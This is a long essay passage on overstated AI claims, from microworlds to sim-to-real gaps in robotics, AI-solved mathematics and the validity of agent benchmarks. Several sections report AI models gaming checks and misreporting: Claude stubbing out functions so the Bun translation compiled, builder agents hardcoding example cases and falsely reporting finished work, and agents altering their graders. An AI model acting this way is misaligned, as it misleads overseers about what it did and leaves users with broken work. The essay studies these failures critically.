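A claim can also grow as people repeat it. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their chess program as "not yet fully debugged" but good in the opening. The next year the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook moves until some point in the middle game. At the same meeting, the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game", which was false even of chess. Dreyfus, who collected these remarks, complains that Newell, Shaw and Simon kept quiet while their program lost its few recorded games. Dreyfus was a hostile source, but he quotes the published versions, and each is stronger than the one before.

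Newspapers could expand a claim within a day. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence".

Researchers needed funding, which gave them a reason to encourage high hopes. Patrick Winston, who by then ran the MIT laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that the fashion for expert systems would end in another disappointment. In his review of *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books, Weizenbaum wrote that the US Defense Department's research agency had spent about $500 million on computer research by 1983. He also noted that the book quoted a Pentagon official who offered to pay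 for an American version of the Japanese project if somebody could think of a good military use. An agency like this funds a program for what it might lead to, so it would probably have rejected a proposal that honestly claimed only to move blocks around a table.

Minsky and Papert used their 1972 report to tell the laboratory's military and civilian funders what their money had achieved, set out a theory of intelligence, and invite young researchers to apply for jobs. Demonstrations, such as Winograd's carefully prepared conversation with SHRDLU, had similarly mixed purposes.

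Donahue argues that because the field has never had an intelligent machine to study, AI papers developed conventions for connecting present-day software to an imagined future. Researchers made the connection by arguing that their programs and the human mind work in fundamentally the same way. A new program therefore had to function and also had to look like a piece of human thought. On this view, each behaviour that a program reproduces in the laboratory is a finished part of an artificial person that somebody will eventually assemble.

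*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958), published in a psychology journal, presented its ideas as a theory of how people think. Winograd's report on SHRDLU and DeepMind's account of its Atari agent also go beyond their experiments to express much grander hopes. Such hopes are natural, since scientists are supposed to explain why their results matter, but the experiments usually don't support them. Readers can easily come to trust the speculation as much as the results.

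### Whether the claims were reasonable at the time

These mistakes are much easier to see now than they were in 1970. SHRDLU was a working prototype that did well under controlled conditions, and engineers often turn such prototypes into useful products. Outsiders who read the conversation might overestimate the program. Its builder and his colleagues knew how simple it was, but they could still infer that perhaps understanding was simpler than everyone had supposed, since so little machinery could handle this much English. If later programs of the same design had been able to talk about any subject, historians would probably call SHRDLU the first machine that understood language.

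This is a good defence of trying to extend the method, since nobody had tried it on a large scale and the only way to find out whether it would work was to try. It is a weaker defence of the confidence and the predicted dates, because several warnings were already in print. Bar-Hillel had explained why early success in translation was misleading. The deadline for Gelernter's three-year prediction had expired in 1963, and the deadline for Simon's ten-year prediction in 1967. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was sympathetic to the field, but in 1961 he suggested that problems like translating languages and recognising patterns might need a different type of computer.

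Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed in the 1960s. He had expected Dreyfus's 1965 report to be poor, but after reading it he judged its criticisms of the AI of the time largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He guesses that he would have found it convincing then, but admits he can't be sure, since he might have assumed that the experts knew better or never picked up a philosopher's report on computers. He also found that the AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus, and often misrepresented him when they did.

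Experts disagreed about how soon computers would reach adult human intelligence. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected it within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

Predicting a date for AI was probably the least defensible part of these claims. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found in *How We're Predicting AI* that experts and non-experts both most often predict that AI is 15 to 25 years away, so the experts' knowledge of the programs may not contribute much to their forecasts. Some mistaken forecasts were too optimistic, but many recent ones underestimated progress.

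Dreyfus made a similar leap in the opposite direction. He concluded from the failures of a few small programs that important kinds of intelligent behaviour would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort". Muehlhauser charitably takes him to mean that digital computers programmed with 1960s techniques couldn't produce such behaviour, and on that reading Dreyfus was mostly right. If he meant it literally, he inferred what no digital computer could do from what some programs couldn't do, with about as little evidence as Simon had for the opposite inference.

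Researchers in 1970 could have tested the existing programs harder, even though they could not have foreseen language models. They could have asked someone unfamiliar with SHRDLU to use it, or had another programmer adapt Winograd's grammar to a different subject and recorded how much had to change. MYCIN's builders had outsiders test their program within the same decade, and the claims they made afterwards have held up.

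## When success in a bounded world did carry over

The best-known microworld programs are mostly disappointments, which is partly why people still write about them. SHRDLU, for example, makes a good story because nobody managed to extend it. A program that did well in a small test and was then used in a warehouse without any trouble would be less interesting to read about.

A list of famous failures can't show how often success in a small world fails to carry over. Suppose 100 programs do well in small worlds and 50 of them also work outside. If historians write about 20 of the failures and only two of the successes, their readers will see a failure rate of 91% instead of 50%. To measure the real rate, somebody has to choose the programs before knowing how they turned out. Gill came close by taking his expert systems from a 1987 catalogue, and about a third of them were still thriving five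 years later.

Lists of successes are also selective. Newman (2026) warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video of a robot may show the only success in 100 attempts. Successes can still help explain why some abilities carry over and others don't.

### Robots that practise in a simulator

Robot builders call their version of the problem the sim-to-real gap, the difference between results in a simulation and results in the setting it imitates. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes a case where the gap was very small. The company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk by trial and error, collecting what it called years of practice in a few hours. It then put the trained network into a real robot, which by Figure's account walked "with no tweaks or changes".

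Walking is easy to simulate because, as one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything". Hammering is much harder because the hammer shifts in the hand, and a simulator has to calculate all the forces and friction between the two. If the calculation is slightly wrong, a robot can learn a way of hammering that works only in the simulator. Lee thinks most useful jobs for robots are more like hammering than walking, and mentions ropes, balloons and half-full glasses of wine as things nobody can simulate well enough.

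Engineers can reduce the gap without making the simulator exact. In domain randomisation, they vary the simulator's settings from one attempt to the next, so that the real world looks to the robot like one more variant. The settings might include friction, weight, lighting and the delay before a motor responds. If R is the reward that a network earns and p is one set of settings, the two methods have different aims:

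```
ordinary training:     maximise R(network, p) for a single p
domain randomisation:  maximise the average of R(network, p) over many p
```

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a light grip when friction is 0.6 or more, and nothing when it is lower, because the object slips. A firm grip earns 8 points at any friction level. If the robot trains in a simulator with friction fixed at 0.6, it learns the light grip and drops every object if real friction is 0.5. If the simulator instead uses 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 equally often, the light grip averages 6 points and the firm grip 8, so the robot learns the firm grip. It then earns 2 points less when friction is 0.6 or more, but it can still hold the object when friction is lower.

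In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train a human-like robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a target position. The score was the number of successful turns in a row, up to 50, before the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The real hand's median score was 13 with randomised training and 0 without it, still far below the median of 50 in simulation. Randomisation also increased the simulated practice the network needed from about three years to about 100.

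The same approach largely failed when OpenAI replaced the block with a ball. The real robot hand managed only a few turns in a row. OpenAI suggested this might be because it had not randomised the settings that affect rolling. CoinRun had a similar weakness, because its generator varied almost everything about a level except the position of the coin.

### From board games to proofs

AlphaZero's training method needs exact rules, a clear result and a great many games. DeepMind's researchers looked for scientific problems they could put into that form. One of the first was how to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

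Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices normally takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is also a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications instead of the usual 64.

In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game for one player. The board is a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move subtracts a pattern that stands for one multiplication, and the game ends when every number is zero, so a shorter game gives a faster method. AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero, found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices in 47 multiplications. That record applied only to a kind of arithmetic used in computing, in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

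AlphaTensor's game was the problem of finding ways to multiply matrices in another form, so there was no sim-to-real gap. Each winning game gives a correct method, which anyone can check by working through the steps. But AlphaTensor was as narrow as the chess programs, and people had to turn a new problem into a game before AlphaZero's method could help with it.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, came closer to a general method for mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language so precise that a computer can check every step. Finding a proof is set up as a game in which the position is the set of statements left to prove, each step of the proof is a move, and the program wins when no statements are left. A step can introduce any number or formula, so there is no short list of legal moves as there is in a board game. AlphaProof therefore uses a language model to suggest promising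 steps.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored high enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total.

### Practising on answers that a computer can check

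AI companies have since trained general-purpose language models in a similar way. They give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests, and have it make many attempts. A program checks each attempt, and training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct ones. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a company can repeat this on an enormous scale.

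AI models solved five of the six Mathematical Olympiad problems in mid-2025. In July 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

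These are famous successes, so they don't give a success rate either. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, but a success rate also requires the number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results that OpenAI published in October after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, of which 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. That rate is more impressive than it would be on a school test, because mathematicians had not solved these problems.

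Lee attributes the progress in mathematics and programming to their very small sim-to-real gaps. Python, for example, follows the same rules in a training exercise as in a company's payroll software. The order of events fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Both fields also have plenty of good written material to learn from, and AI companies employ many people who care about them. The models that did well at the 2025 Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English for people to grade, so automatic checking in Lean can't fully explain the progress.

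Formal proof is still about the clearest case of an ability that carries over, because the same rules apply to every proof. Lean would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exactly as it checks a training exercise. If a problem is too unlike those a model has trained on, the model will probably fail to find a proof, but Lean won't accept a bad one. When McCarthy asked MYCIN about cholera, there was no comparable check on its answer.

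Lean can't check whether the original problem was translated into Lean correctly, and a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. Subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, for example, so a careless translation can change the problem. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

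### Moving half a million lines of code

Software tests are less complete than Lean's rules, because they cover only some of what users do. The translation of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, shows how much those omissions matter. Bun gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5, made by Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs its team.

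Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file into Rust, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth corrected them. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into a form the computer can run, then reported about 16,000 errors in the new code.

Sumner asked Claude to get all the code to compile. Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the copies of Claude that were reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

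Passing Bun's own tests was a much better check. They were written in a third language, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. On one operating system, the 60,624 tests contained nearly 1.4 million individual checks. After 11 days and about $165,000 of computing, the new version passed every test on every system, and Sumner hadn't deleted or skipped any. He estimates the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

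Even so, Bun's account describes 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. In one case, a placeholder number that Claude had left in the code reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects went over the limit. In another, a necessary instruction ran in the version for developers but was missing from the version for users. The team fixed all 19.

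On 27 July, Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the new version still had no stable release, more than ten weeks after Sumner merged it into the main code. He also counted 2,475 unmerged changes from Bun's automated account, nearly twice as many as 18 days earlier. He was right that work remained after the tests passed. But Anthropic had been using the Rust version in its coding product, Claude Code, since June, and Bun announced the release on 20 August.

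The translation therefore took 11 days to pass the tests and another 98 to reach a stable release. The team also added features during those 98 days, so that period doesn't measure how much extra work the tests' omissions caused. The translation did carry over to real use, though, and it was a much larger job than anything the early microworld researchers attempted.

### What the forecasters expected

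Simon expected too much of the programs of 1957, but recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

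| Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | 2026 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
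| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most. But he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That worry was reasonable given the history of microworlds, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small.

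The largest misses in the table were in mathematics and programming. Forecasters were closer on work tasks, and most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet. But revenue also beat the forecast, so forecasters underestimated more than test scores. Some forecasts were too high. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

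### Work that nobody can check automatically

AI seems to be transforming mathematics and programming, but Lee doesn't think it is close to doing the same for law, architecture or sales. Much of this divide is between verifiable tasks, where there is a reliable way to tell whether the answer is right, and open-ended ones. Designing a school curriculum is open-ended, since teachers can disagree about the result for years. Another limit is the speed of human and organisational change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect this to hold back AI's effects on society more than its capabilities do.

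Mathematics itself contains both kinds of work. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take him hours. He also has to think of theorems worth proving, organise the results and understand them, and AI is still bad at some of this. A little arithmetic shows how strong this limit is. If a share s of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, then:

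```
speed-up = 1 / (1 - s)
```

A 50% gain is a speed-up of 1.5, so s, the share of his work that the prover speeds up, is one third. On this simple model, even an infinitely fast prover gives him only a 50% gain if the other two thirds of his work takes as long as before. He suspects that mathematicians will eventually change how they work, which would change the calculation.

Lee expects the divide to slow AI's spread into other professions, because nearly all office work involves other people, and nobody can simulate people well. This difficulty may not be permanent. A company can ask experts to grade open-ended work, or train a second model to imitate their grades. Such a check is slower or less reliable than Lean, and a model may learn to get good grades without doing the job, much as Claude got code past Rust's compiler by writing empty functions. Sumner's remedy worked partly because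 he could later run a million checks on the result.

### Conditions for transfer, and a case that fits them badly

The successes suggest three conditions that make an ability likely to carry over:

- The simulator is accurate about everything that affects the result.
- Training varies whatever the simulator may have wrong and whatever may change in use.
- The check that rewards success in training is also the check that matters in use.

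These conditions also help explain the failures. KataGo had perfect rules and the same definition of winning in every game, but its training rarely included rings of stones. MYCIN's prescriptions satisfied expert judges, but doctors on a ward would also have cared how long it took to type in 50 answers.

General language models that control robots are harder to explain. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 have issued detailed movement commands directly to robots, with no change to the models' weights during the tests. Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, now ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system can now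 do 43% of the tasks reliably (in at least four attempts out of five), up from 25% three months earlier.

If Lee is right that nobody can simulate handling objects well enough, these models shouldn't be doing so well. They may have had more relevant training than outsiders know, since Dong and colleagues say the tests don't show whether the models had learned from robot data or had special training in robotics. Or very broad training may partly replace an accurate simulator. A model that has learned a lot about objects and can check the scene after each movement doesn't have to predict every force correctly, because it can detect that a cup has slipped and try again.

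The models' remaining failures fit the conditions better. Their handling of objects still trails their other abilities, and Playground reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. But a forecaster who had used the three conditions to rule out progress in robotics would have been wrong within months. When the conditions hold, there is good reason to expect an ability to carry over, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it won't. A developer could learn more by training a model without any robot data and then giving it a robot arm to control.

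## What a sandbox score says about an agent's work outside it

Developers usually test an AI agent before letting it control a robot arm or work on a customer database or a company's code. Most of these tests take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can act without affecting the outside world, and most produce a single percentage. How far that percentage can be trusted depends on the test's external validity, the degree to which its results hold outside the test. In 2026 several groups checked this by comparing test results with results from real people, real devices or expert reviewers. The differences were often large, and the test results were sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

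### What each part of a test replaces

τ-Bench (pronounced "tau-bench") is a widely used test of customer-service agents. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe how it works. In a retail task, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, for example to return something from an order. The agent talks to this customer in text. It can use software tools to look up and change records in the shop's database, and it has to follow a written company policy. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's replies for the facts the customer needed. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

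The database is a closed world, rather like SHRDLU's table. It lists every order, and nobody except the agent can change one. The other parts of the test also simplify something:

| Part of the test | What it replaces | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The requests that customers bring | Requests that nobody thought to include |
| Tools | The company's own software | Timeouts, partial failures, several tools that do nearly the same thing |
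| Isolated environment | Live records | Changes that other people make at the same time |
| Simulated user | A customer | Typing errors, misunderstandings, other languages |
| Automatic grader | The judgment of the customer and the company | Cost, delay, and good results that the grader doesn't recognise |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, point out that robot builders have dealt with such omissions for years. The paper sorts them into differences in what an agent observes, what actions it can take, how its surroundings respond and what counts as success. They argue that researchers working on language-model agents are rediscovering the same problems and treating them as new.

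### How the mix of cases changes the result

A test score is an average over all the conditions in the test, such as easy and hard requests, or English and Chinese ones. Each condition counts in proportion to how often the test presents it. Success in real use is also an average, but there each condition counts in proportion to how often it really comes up:

```
test score   = sum over conditions of  (share of test cases) × (success rate)
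real success = sum over conditions of  (share of real cases) × (success rate)
```

Using the same success rates in both lines is generous, because it assumes that the sandbox copies each condition accurately. Even with equal rates, the two results can differ a lot.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the better model depends on the mix of cases. The models had to pass instructions to software tools. When the requests were in English, GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of cases and a Qwen model in 5.5%. When they were in Chinese, the error rates rose to 28.5% for GPT-5 and 46.5% for Qwen. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then filled in a value in Chinese where the tool accepted only English. An English-only test would favour Qwen, but at these error rates GPT-5 would make fewer errors overall once more than about 31% of requests were in Chinese.

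That calculation is possible because somebody had tested both languages. More often, an agent will meet conditions in which nobody has tested it. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in conditions that cover 70% of real cases, and nothing is known about the other 30%. In the worst case it fails at all of those, and in the best case it succeeds at all of them:

```
lowest:   0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 0%   = 63%
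highest:  0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 100% = 93%
```

Running the same test a thousand more times would make the 90% more precise but would barely narrow this range, which is 30 points wide because the test leaves out 30% of the cases. Testing the agent on another 20% of the real cases would cut the range to 10 points, whatever the outcome. If the agent succeeded at half of those, its real success rate would lie between 73% and 83%.

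The extremes are unlikely, and someone who knows the job can often guess where in the range the true figure falls. The missing cases may well be harder than average, since people tend to build tests from cases that are easy to describe and grade. The 70% is also an estimate that can only come from records of real work, so a developer who has a score but no such records can't do this calculation.

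### Simulated customers and real people

Seshadri and colleagues measured how much the simulated user affects a τ-Bench score. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. A developer who updated the customer model along with the agent could therefore report a gain of almost 9 points even if the agent had not improved.

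They then replaced the simulated customer with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed every time.

The agent's overall success rates were fairly close, at 50% with simulated customers (a result of this choice of tasks) and 45.2% with the American participants. But the simulated rates had large errors in opposite directions on different groups of tasks. On tasks that the agent had never completed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks that it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with Americans only 39.0% of the time. Across all six levels, the simulated and real rates differed by an average of 15.1 points.

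Part of the error on the hardest tasks may be luck. An agent that completes a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks that looked impossible were probably just hard. Luck explains the drop from 60% to 39% less well, because a task could have landed at that level by chance whether it was really easier or harder. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have made a big difference.

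The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A single simulated customer can't match both groups, so a company would need to know who its customers are before it could use the score.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people but only 40% of those with simulated customers, who followed their instructions more exactly. However, the human participants were acting out written instructions about orders that weren't theirs, and someone returning their own shoes is less likely to forget which pair. The study also used only one agent, a model from 2024,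 and a newer agent might be better at noticing that a customer is confused.

### Lights that were still on

When an agent controls physical devices, a simulator has to get the timing right as well as the result. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real home by repeating a simulator's trials with real smart lights. They monitored the lights with a camera, after checking that it reliably detected whether a light was on or off.

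The simulator scored all 240 trials as passes, but the camera showed 42 failures, each lasting less than a second, in which the light had not yet done what the command required. In an earlier pilot, the agent switched a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulator scored all five trials as passes, but the camera showed the light still on each time.

All 42 failures disappeared once the lights had settled. The simulator therefore correctly predicted whether the light would respond to the command in all 240 trials, but correctly predicted whether it had responded by the time of the check in only 198 (82.5%). A single figure for "task success" would hide this difference. Timing can also change a score inside a simulator. In SimuHome, the simulator that Zhan and colleagues used, waiting three seconds before grading raises one agent's success at changing lights from 44% to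 62%.

A lamp makes a good test because it does no harm if it goes off a fraction of a second late. Zhan and colleagues are more concerned about devices such as a space heater on a smart plug, which an agent might switch off when the owner's car leaves. The home may have nothing that monitors the heater directly, so the agent has to rely on what the home's software reports. In 20 of the 240 light trials, the software's report was also wrong at the moment of the check.

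Using a second simulator didn't help. Its results matched the first's in every case that both could assess, and both missed the same brief failures. Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence if their builders left out the same thing.

At two other sites, Zhan and colleagues found no trial that passed in the simulator but had a wrong reported or final state. The relays there update their reported state only after the device confirms the change. But the cameras at those sites couldn't time events shorter than a second, so nobody knows whether brief failures like the 42 also happened there. The results show that such failures exist and depend on the equipment, but not how common they are in other homes.

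### Passing the tests and getting merged

Programming has a real-world standard that is fairly easy to study: whether an open-source project's maintainers merge a proposed change into the main code. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, uses 500 real problems from such projects but checks solutions with automatic tests instead of maintainers.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. It didn't tell the maintainers where any fix came from. As a comparison, it included 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI models' results by 68%:

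```
adjusted rate = maintainers' acceptance rate / 68%
```

For example, if the maintainers would accept a model's fixes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' rates averaged about 24 points lower than their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Some of the rejected fixes were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't solve the original problem.

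METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its material in training.

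Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, has tried to build the maintainers' judgment into a test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any requirement classed as a "blocker" scores zero.

Code can work correctly and still be unacceptable. One FrontierCode task calls for a new function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the same place. The user sees the same message, so this solution would pass an ordinary test. It scores zero on FrontierCode because if the maintainers later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there.

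In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter requirements. On average, the model solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1. All six models in its comparison scored lower on the new version:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
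| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Less than 8 points separated the first of these models from the last on the older version, but the gap is almost 22 points on the new one, and SWE-2 falls from third place to last. The earlier scores could have badly misled a developer choosing between the models for large changes. Cognition changed the tasks and the requirements together, so the table can't show which caused the drop.

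FrontierCode is still a sandbox test. Maintainers wrote its requirements, but automatic tests and a language model grade the solutions. The 45.5% score combines many requirements with different weights, so it isn't the share of solutions that maintainers would merge. To measure that share, somebody would have to repeat METR's experiment with FrontierCode's solutions.

### Eleven scores of 90 that became 9.9

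*AgentSWE* reports a much larger drop (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026; this is a different Wang from the one whose team attacked KataGo). Wang and colleagues asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers or turning documents into slides. The builder received a written description of what the customer wanted and two example cases, which it could use to test its work while building. Wang and colleagues then ran the finished agent on six cases that the builder had never seen.

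Eleven attempts to build a complete agent ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the two examples. The resulting agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of them had the two examples written into its code.

The fall from 90 to 9.9 resembles the generalisation gap in CoinRun, where agents did better on familiar levels than on new ones. It doesn't show a difference between testing and real use, because both scores come from a sandbox. The shares in the weighting formula explain much of the fall. The two examples covered a small part of the customer's description, and Wang and colleagues designed the six unseen cases to include the rest. A builder that satisfied only the examples had therefore done well on conditions that made up a small share of the final test. But the description stated everything the unseen cases would check, so a careful builder could have anticipated them.

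The figure also exaggerates the typical drop, because it comes from the attempts with the best scores on the examples. When Wang and colleagues had a builder redo all ten of these jobs, with more running time for each case, the averages were 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases, which is still a serious gap. Newer builders may do better, because the strongest OpenAI builder in the study was GPT-5.6 Sol, which GPT-6 Astra had already overtaken.

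The builders' reports were not a reliable check either. In 6 of 42 final reports on complete agents, the builder claimed to have finished something when its own records showed otherwise. Another builder modified an agent that then left four of its five required sections empty on every unseen case but reported that its run was complete.

### When a score is too low

A bad test can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of both kinds of error, found by reading logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers online, looked up the later, corrected version of a program, or altered the code that graded them. Others were too low because a tool was missing or broken, or because the grader rejected good answers.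 Adding missing tools often raised scores by more than 10%. One test accepted such a narrow range of numerical answers that it underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

Graders for coding benchmarks are often too rigid because they reuse tests from open-source projects. As OpenAI explains, programmers write those tests to check one particular change. A different solution can solve the same problem and still fail, for instance because it names a function differently. METR found little of this in its sample, where the automatic tests rejected a good fix for only 1 of 27 problems.

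The harness, or the software around a model, can matter more than the choice of model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that scores for the same model on SWE-bench differed by up to 29.8 points between harnesses, while the top thirty entries on the leaderboard were only 8.8 points apart. This comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so the harness may not account for the whole difference. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores for the same models improved significantly in February 2026, after Epoch AI upgraded its harness and environments and changed the limits on how much text a model could use.

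Kirgis and colleagues also found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline version of τ-Bench. In nine, the supposedly correct answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer unclear instructions, and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. On average, the 13 agents tested completed 20.8% of the tasks in all five attempts. Without the flawed tasks, the average was 40.0%, which means it was only 1.6% on the flawed ones. Dropping the hardest tasks will raise any score, and the search for errors had started with tasks that nearly every agent failed. But Kirgis and colleagues also checked the tasks by hand, so most of the increase probably reflects real mistakes in the test.

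The same kind of test can also err in the opposite direction. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. Doing nothing can pass a task when the right response is to refuse a request, because the grader then checks for an unchanged database.

Caban argues that errors in the tasks, the simulated users and the grading compound. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of what a test is meant to measure, the final score keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. He presents this as a rule of thumb, not a proven law, and it is probably best taken as a warning. Errors can also cancel out, as they did when Seshadri and colleagues' simulated and real averages came within 5 points of each other. The overall score can then be nearly right even when the scores for most individual conditions are wrong.

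### Why developers still need sandboxes

Despite these problems, a sandbox is a better place than real work to compare two agents, because agents doing real work will rarely get the same jobs. A sandbox can give both of them the same customer, the same order and the same policy. It also lets researchers change one thing at a time, and much of what they know about the weaknesses of sandboxes comes from experiments that would be impossible without that control. For example, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces τ-Bench's simulated users with people while keeping the agent and the grading the same.

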